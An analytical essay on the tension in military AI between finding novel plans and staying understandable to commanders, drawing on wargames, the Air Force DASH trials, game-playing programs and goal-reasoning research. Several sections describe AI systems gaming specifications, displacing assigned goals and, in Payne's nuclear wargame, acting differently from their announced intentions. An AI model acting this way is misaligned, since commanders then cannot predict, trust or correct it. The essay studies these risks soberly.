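# Whether military AI can be both useful for goals humans cannot reach alone and understandable to its operators

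## What is the conflict between usefulness and understanding?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human judgement. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, lists recruitment, training, logistics, equipment maintenance, surveillance and targeting among its uses. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes it as a generally recognised operational reality by March 2025. The hard questions concern the systems closest to the use of force. Some of these are decision-support systems: software that recommends targets, plans or priorities to a human who decides. Others are autonomous systems, machines that choose their own actions towards a set aim without a human directing each one. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human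 intervention. (As Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, points out, that definition takes in weapons that are decades old, such as missiles that home on radar emissions, and many of them contain no AI at all.)

The commander is the officer who sets the aim, authorises the use of the system and answers for the result. The operator activates the system, supervises it or acts on its output. Both have reason to want a machine that they understand and that achieves what a human staff could not. These two goals conflict when the machine is valuable because it finds a novel solution, meaning a plan or action that achieves the aim and that the operators would not have found themselves.

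### A plan that looks reckless

In 1863 the Union general Ulysses S. Grant, stalled outside the Confederate city of Vicksburg, cut his army off from its supply lines and marched it between two enemy forces to attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected a defeat, because military doctrine at the time called for secure supplies and a safe base, but the plan worked. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect advanced AI to produce plans that look as strange to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman.

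Suppose a modern corps has stalled, and a planning system recommends a march of this kind as the best course of action (the military term for a plan that a staff proposes to its commander). The staff judges it reckless. The system gives it a high probability of success, but nobody at headquarters can explain how it reached that number. The commander can order the march without understanding why it should work, or refuse and perhaps give up the best chance of the campaign, possibly to an enemy who does act on such advice.

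A brilliant plan and a broken one can look the same to a commander. The system may have found a weakness in the enemy's position that the staff overlooked, or it may have left out something every officer in the room knows, such as how much fuel there is. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an example of such an omission from a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team planned with Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and Donovan's first recommendation ignored resource limits. The plan looked valid, but half an hour into play the team saw the flaw. One member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

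Neither story is strong evidence of how often staffs misjudge plans. Vicksburg is famous because it succeeded, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal; it also concerns a model from 2024. But the stories show that a staff can distrust a good plan or trust a bad one. If the staff could follow the reasons for a recommendation, they could check whether it depended on a real weakness in the enemy's position or on overlooking a fuel convoy.

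With an autonomous system, the commander has to make the same choice earlier. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) distinguishes autonomy, a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, from intelligence, its ability to determine the best course of action. A planning system can be highly intelligent but have no autonomy, so the commander sees each strange proposal and can veto it. If the system is autonomous, the commander has to accept strange actions when authorising the mission, before anyone knows what they will be.

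### Three ways in which a machine can exceed people

The conflict is not equally severe for every useful machine. Much military AI offers speed and scale at a task that people already know how to do. Israel's target-generation system Habsora, or "the Gospel", belongs here: according to the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Israeli officials credited it with raising the number of targetable sites in Gaza from an earlier 50 a year. An intelligence analyst knows what evidence a target needs and, given an afternoon, could work through a single nomination. What the analyst lacks is the afternoon. (Whether anyone outside could retrace the software's own route to a nomination is another matter, since, as Marijan notes, Israel has released little about how its systems function.)

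Other machines optimise better than people do, but by a method people already use. To plan a division's transport, staff officers compare ways of moving the required tonnage with the available trucks and passable roads, then keep the best one. An optimisation program does the same with vastly more allocations. Officers could not have produced the resulting timetable by hand, but they can check that no truck is in two places at once and that every unit gets its ammunition. The staff also chose whether the program should minimise hours or fuel.

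Even experts may be unable to follow a machine's novel solution. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) retells an episode recorded by the AI pioneer Donald Michie to motivate the need for machine answers that humans can follow. In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program for the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. The computer had worked out what to do in every possible position and stored the moves in a table. Thompson invited International Masters to play the queen's side against it, and they could not win even after many attempts. Michie then imagined a system that does the industrial or military equivalent of "separating its King and Rook", a defensive move that baffles the expert watching it.

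People need more time to follow a fast machine, and they need a way to check an optimiser's answer against constraints they wrote. The conflict is sharpest with a novel solution, because the staff would normally check a plan against their own sense of what is sound, and that sense is now in doubt. Some novel solutions are obvious once somebody points them out, and those cause no dilemma. The dilemma arises when a solution still looks wrong after a competent staff has examined it. Hill and Blair hold that the more creative a machine's judgement is, the less comprehensible it will be at first sight.

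### Two readings of "goals humans cannot reach alone"

The phrase can mean that humans set the goal and the machine reaches it by means they did not foresee. Armies already work this way with people. Under the doctrine of mission command, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. When the plan fails, subordinates rely on the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) considers mission orders well suited to autonomous systems because they supply constraints and objectives without fixing the method. Its example is an uncrewed ground vehicle that operates within the commander's intent.

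The typical danger on this reading is specification gaming, or meeting the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose a commander orders a system to stop enemy vehicles from crossing a river tonight, and it destroys the only bridge. This meets the objective but ruins the operation, because the commander needed the bridge for tomorrow's advance.

On the other reading, the machine forms a goal of its own during the mission. Some of this is ordinary planning, as when a vehicle ordered to watch a road adopts the intermediate goal of reaching high ground. It becomes a problem when the new goal displaces the assigned one. Wilcox and Metcalf raise this problem about initiative in general, asking what happens when a tactical initiative in effect replaces the original operational goals with new ones. Spazian and colleagues record that states discussing autonomous weapons at the United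 Nations have also considered the ability to "self-initiate" as a characteristic of such weapons. The same review repeats a 2018 UNIDIR finding that intelligent systems do not spontaneously become more autonomous, because humans choose to give them more autonomy. That finding concerns how much autonomy people grant and does not guarantee that a system will stay within those limits.

The case for usefulness assumes that humans set the goal. A machine might well suggest a better goal than the one it was given, but a commander who adopts the suggestion has then set that goal. If the machine pursues the new goal without asking, the result is useful to the commander only by luck.

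### Predictability, understandability and explanation

"Understanding a machine" can mean several different things. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, starts from the demands that AI do what people expect of it (predictability) and that it do so for intelligible reasons (understandability). In a passage that Wood quotes, Holland Michel distinguishes technical from operational predictability using the example of an autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may be exceptionally reliable and have high technical predictability, which means roughly that it performs as it did in testing. But it is operationally unpredictable, because its operators do not know what lies inside the tunnels and so cannot know which actions it will take there. British military doctrine makes a similar distinction in its definition of autonomy.

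Four terms follow from this:

- *Predictability of results*: how well people can foresee whether the system will achieve its aim within its limits.
- *Predictability of actions*: how well people can foresee the particular steps the system will take.
- *Understandability*: how far a given person can grasp why the system does what it does.
- *Explanation*: information that a system gives about its reasons, which may or may not reflect how it reached its output.

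*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) describes a system that capably and reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but takes no account of civilians nearby. People can foresee that it will hit the vehicle but not whether the strike will be lawful, so its results are predictable only in a sense too narrow for a commander. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) also distinguishes predictability from reliability, because a failure can be predictable too. For example, a sensor that always fails in fog is unreliable there, but an operator can plan around it.

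Each of the four can exist without the others. The tunnel drone gives predictable results through unpredictable actions. A mine-clearing vehicle that follows a fixed grid has a predictable path, but nobody knows whether it will find every mine. Thompson's chess table has predictable actions, since a person can look up its reply to any position, but the masters could not see the point of the moves. A missile-defence gun that fires on objects based on their speed and heading is easy for its crew to understand without an explanation from the gun, but they cannot predict what it will shoot at because that depends on what flies past.

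An explanation is especially risky when it leaves operators without an understanding of how the system reached its output. Wood cites an image classifier that produced heat maps, which highlight the areas of a picture that counted as evidence for a label. For a picture of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked remarkably similar. Marijan describes another common technique, which fits a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to the outputs of a complicated one. People can read the tree, but it is an approximation, and the complicated model may have reached its output by another route.

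These gaps matter more for learned systems than for programmed ones. Engineers write the rules of a programmed system, and a patient reader can trace an input through them to the output. In a learned system, engineers choose a structure and a training procedure, which adjusts numerical values (billions or more in a large language model) until the outputs fit the examples or earn a high score. Mihály Héder points out that anyone with access can inspect every one of those values and still lack an adequate explanation of what the system does.

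Wood thinks that people who worry about unpredictable actions often ask too much, since nobody can say exactly what a human soldier, or even a fully deterministic program, will do in an unmapped tunnel. He thinks the sensible test is whether people can predict what the system will do given a certain input. That test is fair, but learned systems can fail it too. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes to an input may produce chaotic changes in the output. Cummings (2026) adds in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* that generative AI can introduce uncontrolled non-determinism, so identical inputs may give different outputs.

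Sources also disagree about whether predicting a system's behaviour requires understanding it. Wood argues that a soldier who knows when a simple autonomous weapon will and won't work can use it responsibly without knowing why. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argues that users who don't sufficiently understand a system become less able to predict its behaviour. Both can be right in different situations, because experience with a system is a good guide in conditions similar to those in which it was gained. A commander considering a novel solution in an unfamiliar war has much less of that experience, and so has more need to understand the reasons for the solution.

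### Who needs to understand what

Whether a system is understandable depends on who is trying to understand it. Zhou and Danks conclude in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* that people with different goals need different types of intelligibility. At least five roles in a military system have different goals and so need different types.

| Role | What this person has to judge | What this person needs to understand |
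| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | How to correct unwanted behaviour | How the model works as a whole, and why it fails in odd cases |
| Tester | Whether performance in trials will carry over to operations | Which conditions the trials covered, and where performance breaks down |
| Commander | Whether to authorise this use for this aim | Likely results, limits and the ways in which the system can fail |
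| Operator | Whether to accept or stop this output now | What the system will do in the present situation, and the signs of an error |
| Investigator | Why harm occurred and who could have foreseen it | The path from the recorded inputs to the action |

Marijan asks whether a commander must understand how each node of an AI system connects. Under this division of labour, the commander can leave that to the designer. A commander who did understand the connections would still need to know how the system copes with conditions such as snow or decoys. The tester's job is harder than it looks. When presenting a later study by Holland Michel, UNIDIR warned that autonomous systems cannot always perform as well in real use as they did in testing.

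Only the operator's row is contested. According to guidance from the University of York, end users need explanations of individual decisions, while developers mostly need to interpret the whole model. Wood argues that explanations serve designers and troubleshooters, and that soldiers in combat need familiarity with the particular system, gained through practice. Much depends on how much time the operators have. A missile-defence crew with seconds to act cannot read even a good explanation, but a planning staff with two days before an offensive can, and the planning staff would be the ones to receive the reckless-looking plan.

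How well an operator can understand a system also depends on the operator's expertise. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because a particular user lacks the capacity to interrogate them, from systems that are opaque in principle, which nobody can understand, including their developers. Training or a better-qualified adviser can help with opacity in practice. Opacity in principle is sometimes most serious for investigators. Spazian and colleagues note that after an attack, somebody has to establish why the system behaved as it did and whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated the effects. If the system had authority to rewrite its own program during the mission, no one may be able to be certain what code was running when it fired.

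## What could machines find that military staffs would not?

A plan that looks reckless poses a dilemma only if machines sometimes find good plans that a competent staff would miss. They clearly do in games, but the evidence from military planning is more limited, and most of it concerns how quickly software can produce familiar kinds of plans.

### Discoveries in games

In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered the national tournament of *Trillion Credit Squadron*, a science-fiction wargame in which players design a fleet on a fixed budget, then fight with it. He designed his fleet with EURISKO, a program that simulated battles between fleets, drew rules of thumb about ship design from the results, and applied them to the next fleet. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, this took weeks and some 10,000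 battles. Lenat split the credit 60/40 between himself and the program. He wrote that EURISKO had produced the innovative designs, but that he had occasionally caught flawed design rules that would have wasted a lot of time.

*The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, by the hobbyist collins355, lists 96 ships, 75 of them from a single class of slow, armoured missile carriers built out of small asteroids. According to a passage by the writer K. Eric Drexler, reproduced in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet*, the other contestants laughed at the fleet and then lost to it. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a different EURISKO fleet.

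People understood within months what had beaten them. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) explained in a few lines that the "Rocks" had won the first season instead of the shiny "Star Destroyers", and that the best weapon was the nuclear missile. So EURISKO's fleet was a solution that experienced players hadn't found but could easily follow once they had seen it. It was also specific to that tournament. Players have since pointed out that the format did not penalise a fleet for ships that would have fallen behind during a campaign. A program that had to plan for a whole war would have designed a different fleet.

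AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, is the example military writers cite most. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It had learned from records of human games and then from a very large number of games against itself. Hill and Blair recount that Go masters at first dismissed its 37th move in the second game as a mistake, and that the move proved pivotal. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human player choosing that move at about one in 10,000.

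In the fourth game of the same match, Lee played an unexpected 78th move, and several of AlphaGo's replies looked as odd as move 37 had in the second game. These replies were plain errors, and AlphaGo lost. A spectator who had learned from move 37 to trust the program's strange moves would have trusted these too.

Go players can see the whole board, but machines have also found new strategies in games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards or troops. The poker program Libratus beat champions with betting patterns that professionals had long condemned, and Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* adds that people who later tried to copy these patterns often failed. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used strategies that top players called "unimaginably unusual". All these programs could practise thousands or millions of times under exactly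 the rules that would apply in the real matches.

### From the simulator to a real aircraft

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams wrote programs to fly simulated F-16 fighters armed only with guns. The winning program, by a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. It scored many of its hits head-on, in the brief moment when the two aircraft rushed towards each other.

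Human pilots know about this attack, but Air Force training rules forbid it because the aircraft may collide, so pilots get little practice at it. The program found value in a tactic that people had ruled out, and it could aim more precisely than they could. The simulator also gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no pilot has in combat. It is debatable whether this counts as a novel solution, because the pilots' reaction was closer to "I would never do that" than to "I would never have thought of that."

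DARPA and the Air Force next put learned software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots. Such software first flew the aircraft in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA did not say who won. Moving from the simulator to a real aircraft took a lot of work, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights. The flights are good evidence that software trained in simulation can handle a real jet in a close fight, but weak evidence for new tactics, since the aircraft had to fly within safety limits and air forces expect to fight mostly with missiles at long range.

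A machine is also useful only if its operators leave it on. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions an earlier DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot was convinced that the tool would endanger him and switched it off before it could help.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The best public evidence about planning software comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of experiments that began in April 2025. Each lasts about two weeks and focuses on a task done by battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Software teams watch battle managers do the task without machine help, then build a tool for it. The organisers compare crews' performance with and without the tool.

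The second experiment, in July 2025, tested choosing a weapon for a target that the crew had already identified. Six industry teams and one Air Force team took part. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, written by Henley, reports that the AI made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The AI's accuracy was on par with the human crews'. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

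Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force in the group that runs DASH, was more reserved. He told The War Zone that the software took about eight seconds where operators took 16 minutes, but that its courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target hidden by cloud. He expected that humans would have to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future. He also gave a lower count of options, with ten from the software and three from the crew. A Royal Australian Air Force summary of a DASH experiment also reports three times as many solutions. The larger figure may count everything the software generated and the smaller one only what a crew received for a single problem, but the US Air Force's account doesn't define an option.

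In September 2025 the third experiment moved on to full courses of action. A plan for a bomber strike, for example, had to include the route, refuelling, reconnaissance and suppression of air defences. American, Canadian and British operators worked with seven software teams. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the plans from the best systems were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard.

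| Experiment | Task | Time with software | Time without it | Options | Share judged workable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | Under 10 seconds | About 16 minutes | 30 times as many (Air Force account); 10 against 3 (General Claude) | On par with human crews |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a complete course of action | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes | Multiple plans; no ratio given | 97% for the best software; 48% for people |
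| MASH, May 2026 | Identify possible actions, choose weapons and build plans | Five or six taskings in the time of one (one officer's estimate) | 50 to 60 minutes per tasking | No ratio given | No figure given |

The 97% figure compares the best software with typical human performance, so it doesn't show how the average tool did. The simulation could not fully represent weather, and the organisers announced its effects by hand, as airfield closures or delays. That matters because weather had caused the mismatch that General Claude described two months earlier. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good starting point. This fits an ordinary use of planning software, in which the crew corrects a plan drafted by the tool.

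Trained operators know that a plan must allow for fuel, so if fewer than half of their plans passed, they were probably short of time or facing a strict scoring rule. In that case, software that checks fuel, timing and routes on every plan would do better without using any idea the operators lacked.

In May 2026, a successor called MASH combined tools from the earlier experiments into one workflow. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could do five or six with the tool. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told reporters that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a crew led by a Space Force officer. Henley gives no times or success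 rates for it in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, but Ohlund describes a shift towards game theory and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

None of these experiments measured novelty, and their scoring may have penalized it. If experienced battle managers decided which plans were viable, they would have marked down a plan that seemed unsound to them. Grant's march to Vicksburg might have been in the failing 3%. To test for novelty, researchers would take the machine plans that experts reject at first sight, play them out against a capable opponent, and count how many beat the crew's own plan. The Air Force's accounts contain no such count, though the 300 candidate solutions per problem may well have included some good surprises.

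### Surprising play that was not good play

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of treating surprise as a sign of quality. Payne had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total and included one game for each model against a copy of itself.

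Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest to predict. Its actions matched its announcements only half of the time, compared with 72–75% for the other two models. It also won least, with four victories in 12 games against the other models, while GPT-5.2 won six and Claude Sonnet 4 won eight. In one game it deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. (GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice. Payne's main text attributes both cases to random accidents that the simulation added to already extreme choices, although some of his footnotes record them as the model's own decisions.)

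Surprise did sometimes help a model win. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, partly because it escalated suddenly after opponents had come to rely on its restraint. The scoring counted these wins as victories even when they involved nuclear strikes, but a real government might not. Specification gaming arises from this kind of difference between a score and the purpose it is meant to serve.

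Perhaps the most useful finding for planners is that no model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ran from a minimal one to complete surrender, in any game, however badly it was losing. A staff that relied on these models to widen its options would have got a narrower range than a group of diplomats could supply.

The study is small, and its design shaped some of the behaviour. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The study offers little evidence about how current models would perform as military planners, but it does offer a clear case in which the most erratic player was the weakest.

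### Machines that revise their goals

In DASH and in Payne's games, people supplied the objective. David Aha and his colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory have worked on more ambitious autonomy, where a system can change its goal when events make its plan obsolete. They call this goal reasoning, and they call one well-known version of it goal-driven autonomy. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes an early example, a program called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). Molineaux, Klenk and Aha also tried the approach in a navy strategy simulation, and *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) still cites that work.

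Suppose that an uncrewed underwater vehicle has orders to survey a stretch of seabed. It would reason in four steps:

1. *Notice a discrepancy.* The vehicle's plan includes expectations about what it should observe at each stage. It expected quiet water and now detects an engine.
2. *Explain the discrepancy.* It looks for a hidden fact that would account for the noise, such as a fishing boat on its usual route or a patrol craft searching for it. Logicians call this abductive reasoning, which means inferring a likely cause from its effects. (An "explanation" in this sense is a hypothesis about the world. It is not written for an operator, though an operator could read it.)
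3. *Form a new goal.* If a patrol craft is the likeliest cause, the vehicle adds the goal of staying undetected.
4. *Choose among the goals.* It can pursue the survey, hide, or hide first and finish the survey later. The choice depends on priorities, on what is still feasible and on whether the goals conflict.

*GRAVITAS* (2019) describes a simulated test much like this one, in which an underwater vehicle surveying an area had to change its goal in response to a nearby uncrewed surface vessel. ActorSim, a software toolkit for research on such systems, generates one or more plans for a goal, checks events against them and tries another plan if the first fails. According to *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024), the system can also defer a goal until conditions improve or, in the worst case, drop it and formulate new ones. In the same work, a human trainer can propose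 a different goal, and the system then updates its rules and follows the trainer's preference in similar situations. Its tests used a simulator for urban search and rescue.

Goal reasoning is appealing for a vehicle that is out of radio contact. The danger is that a new goal will displace the assigned one, as when a vehicle hides for so long that its survey is no longer useful. Yet a system that reasons this way may be easier to follow than AlphaGo. It records what it expected, observed and inferred, and which goal it then adopted, so an operator can dispute a particular step, for example by pointing out that a contact was a trawler. ARTUE's designers also wrote the knowledge it used to generate new goals, so they would recognise a goal it adopted even if the timing surprised them. Such simulations show that machines can adapt their aims sensibly, but they offer little support for the idea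 that machines will discover military purposes nobody had considered.

### The argument from rivalry

The evidence for brilliant machine plans is limited, but the usual argument for accepting one without understanding it, which Hill and Blair also make, is that the enemy might. Breaking Defense reported an earlier form of this argument from a US Army War College conference that Hill helped to organise. The argument is that commanders who refuse plans they cannot understand will also refuse some that are deeply weird but would work, while an opponent who trusts such plans will still have those options.

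Delay also has disadvantages. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations and lost time questioning the system's logic.

The argument depends heavily on how many strange plans are good. Let *p* be the share of strange plans that would work, *G* the gain from such a plan compared with the staff's own, and *L* the loss from a broken one. Accepting every strange plan pays on average only if

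*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a broken plan does as much harm as a good plan does good, more than half of the strange plans must be good for them to be worth using. If it does three times as much harm, more than three-quarters must be. The threshold is high for campaign plans, because a broken one can lose an army, and much lower for an unusual radar search pattern that the crew can abandon after ten minutes. The 97% from DASH can't be used as *p*, because it covers all the plans from the best software, not just those an expert would have refused.

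The rival faces the same trade-off. An enemy who accepts every strange plan its AI proposes will sometimes outmanoeuvre a cautious opponent and sometimes send its forces out without fuel. An enemy's success with AI does not automatically improve the advice one's own AI gives. That success strengthens the case for accepting the advice only if the advice would offset the enemy's advantage.

Part of the argument survives, and it is important. A force that refuses everything it doesn't understand gets no benefit from the good surprises, while a force that can sort good surprises from bad ones gets most of the benefit with much less of the harm. The advantage therefore goes to the force that sorts best, which may not be the one that trusts its machines most. Hill and Blair end up near this view. They do not recommend blind acceptance, and they want independent systems to check one another's plans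 before a commander acts.

### How far war resembles a game

Critics reply that AlphaGo is a poor guide to *p* in war. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that current AI is essentially a way of making prediction easier, in the broad sense of filling in missing information from data. A decision also needs judgement about which outcomes matter. AI therefore does best where good data are plentiful and people agree on what they want, as in much of logistics and maintenance. Command in war often lacks both. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that learned systems generalise from many past examples, while a commander has to infer what is going on from a few ambiguous clues in a situation with no close precedent.

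Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, described the same difficulty on 30 November 2026, saying that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" in wargames, even for American forces. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, also reports that China is hard to simulate because it has fought no major regional conflict recently enough for American analysts to learn from. Enemies also tamper with data, whereas a Go player can't forge the position of a stone. Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* warned in 2019 that data in a war with Russia or China would be to some extent unreliable, incomplete and deliberately falsified.

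A lack of historical data is not decisive by itself. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, without any human games. EURISKO had no records of earlier tournaments either. But both had a simulator whose rules were the real rules. The strongest form of the objection is that nobody has a simulator of war accurate enough for a program to practise in and learn lessons that can be trusted. A program that searches hard for winning plans in a flawed simulator will tend to exploit its errors, because plans that do so look as good as brilliant ones until someone tries them.

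However, accuracy varies a great deal across military problems. Engineers understand the physics of flight well, and software trained on it could fly the X-62A. Schedules for trucks and tankers depend on known distances and fuel consumption. Novel solutions to problems like these deserve serious attention, and people can often test them cheaply before anyone's life depends on them. A plan that relies on an enemy general losing his nerve is at the other extreme. Niewood suggested that AI might help there by simulating the personas of commanders and operators. Payne's results are a reason for caution, since none of his simulated leaders ever made a concession and real leaders sometimes do.

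ARTUE is a partial exception to Hunter and Bowen's point about inference from a few clues, because it reasons from an unexpected effect to a likely cause. But it relies on conditions and effects that its designers described in advance, while an officer who meets a new kind of deception has to think of a cause that nobody has described.

### Speed and scale in fielded systems

Most of the demonstrated value of systems already in service comes from doing familiar work faster and on a larger scale. Aegis, the air and missile defence system on dozens of US Navy warships, recommends which weapon to use against which target and can fire by itself when its crew is overwhelmed. It follows rules engineers wrote in advance. Israeli officials praised Habsora for producing more targets, and MASH crews got through more taskings in an hour.

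Combat use in 2026 has added stronger claims that AI is beneficial, but not that it finds plans people would miss. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" during the US operation Epic Fury (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). That could be a very large benefit, but it does not imply that the tool found a course of action its users would have missed even with more time. Some force may have a machine-made stratagem that it keeps secret, because a stratagem stops working once the enemy has read about it. But a success that remains secret can't be used as public evidence for trusting strange plans.

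Speed is still an important advantage. In 2019 Brigadier General David Kumashiro of the Air Force asked how humans could comprehend and react to "thousands of kill chains" at once (a kill chain is the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it). A ship's crew may know how to assign an interceptor to a missile but be unable to do it by hand for a hundred missiles in two minutes. If software makes the assignments, the crew can't check each one while the missiles are in the air, but they can study the rules beforehand and the recordings afterwards. If the software pairs an infrared weapon with a target under thick cloud, they can explain exactly what is wrong.

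## Must a machine that outperforms its operators be beyond their understanding?

Hill and Blair expect the best machine-made plans to be the hardest to understand. If they are right, better engineering can't remove the dilemma over the reckless-looking plan, because the plans most worth having will be the ones that nobody at headquarters can follow. Their argument has three premises:

1. *Strategic acuity.* In certain complex domains, advanced AI will make far more creative and effective judgements than people can. It finds faint patterns in huge amounts of data, and it can practise against itself without inheriting human habits.
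2. *Creativity against comprehensibility.* The more creative and less obvious a judgement is, the less of it a commander will understand at first.
3. *A practical limit on explanation.* Advanced systems will be unable to convey the full reasons for such a judgement to someone who has to decide in real time.

They conclude that commanders will have to either act on advice they don't fully understand or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who uses AI.

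Hill and Blair word their premises carefully, referring to *immediate* comprehensibility and to conveying the reasons *fully* and in *real time*. A staff might still understand a strange plan after two days of work, or understand enough of it to decide. In closing, they make the bolder prediction that the most effective AI strategies will "frequently defy human logic".

They offer no measurements to support the link between creativity and incomprehensibility, and EURISKO's fleet is a counterexample, since it surprised experienced players but was easy to explain afterwards. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* also disputes the claim of strategic acuity, arguing that computers of any power face severe limits in predicting complex environments. Even if machines with such acuity do arrive, people might still be able to understand their plans.

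### What nobody can predict about a better player

An older argument seems to reach Hill and Blair's conclusion by logic alone. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To describe the brilliant thing such a character would do, an author would have to think of it first.

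Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, developed this idea. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies it to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If an amateur could predict every move Deep Blue would make, the amateur could play those moves and do as well as Deep Blue. But Deep Blue plays far better, so the amateur can't predict every move. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) presents the same reasoning as a proof by contradiction about a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.

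The reasoning is sound, but it only rules out predicting *every* move. If a machine wins because of one superb move in a game of 40, a good player might predict the other 39.

Arbital adds the condition "without machine aid" because anyone with a copy of the program can run it on the same position and see its move. Armed forces can likewise run a copy of their software on thousands of imagined situations before they deploy it, but they still won't know which situation the enemy will create.

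Most importantly, the argument is about foresight, and people often understand a move they failed to foresee. Sherman predicted a defeat at Vicksburg, but he could have understood a good explanation of why the march worked.

Yudkowsky was mainly interested in what remains predictable. In his October 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would guess the same move for both in any given position, but he still expects Kasparov to win. In another example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, and he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

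In the terms used here, the results are predictable even though the actions are not. But Yudkowsky can only predict that he will reach the airport if he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. A military system may fail any of these conditions. It may pursue the wrong goal and destroy the only bridge, plan badly and leave out fuel, or misjudge its surroundings because it was trained in a different theatre, especially if the enemy is trying to deceive it. Kasparov's win was also predictable because his opponent was weaker. When both armies have excellent planning software, nobody can predict the winner from the quality of one side's software alone.

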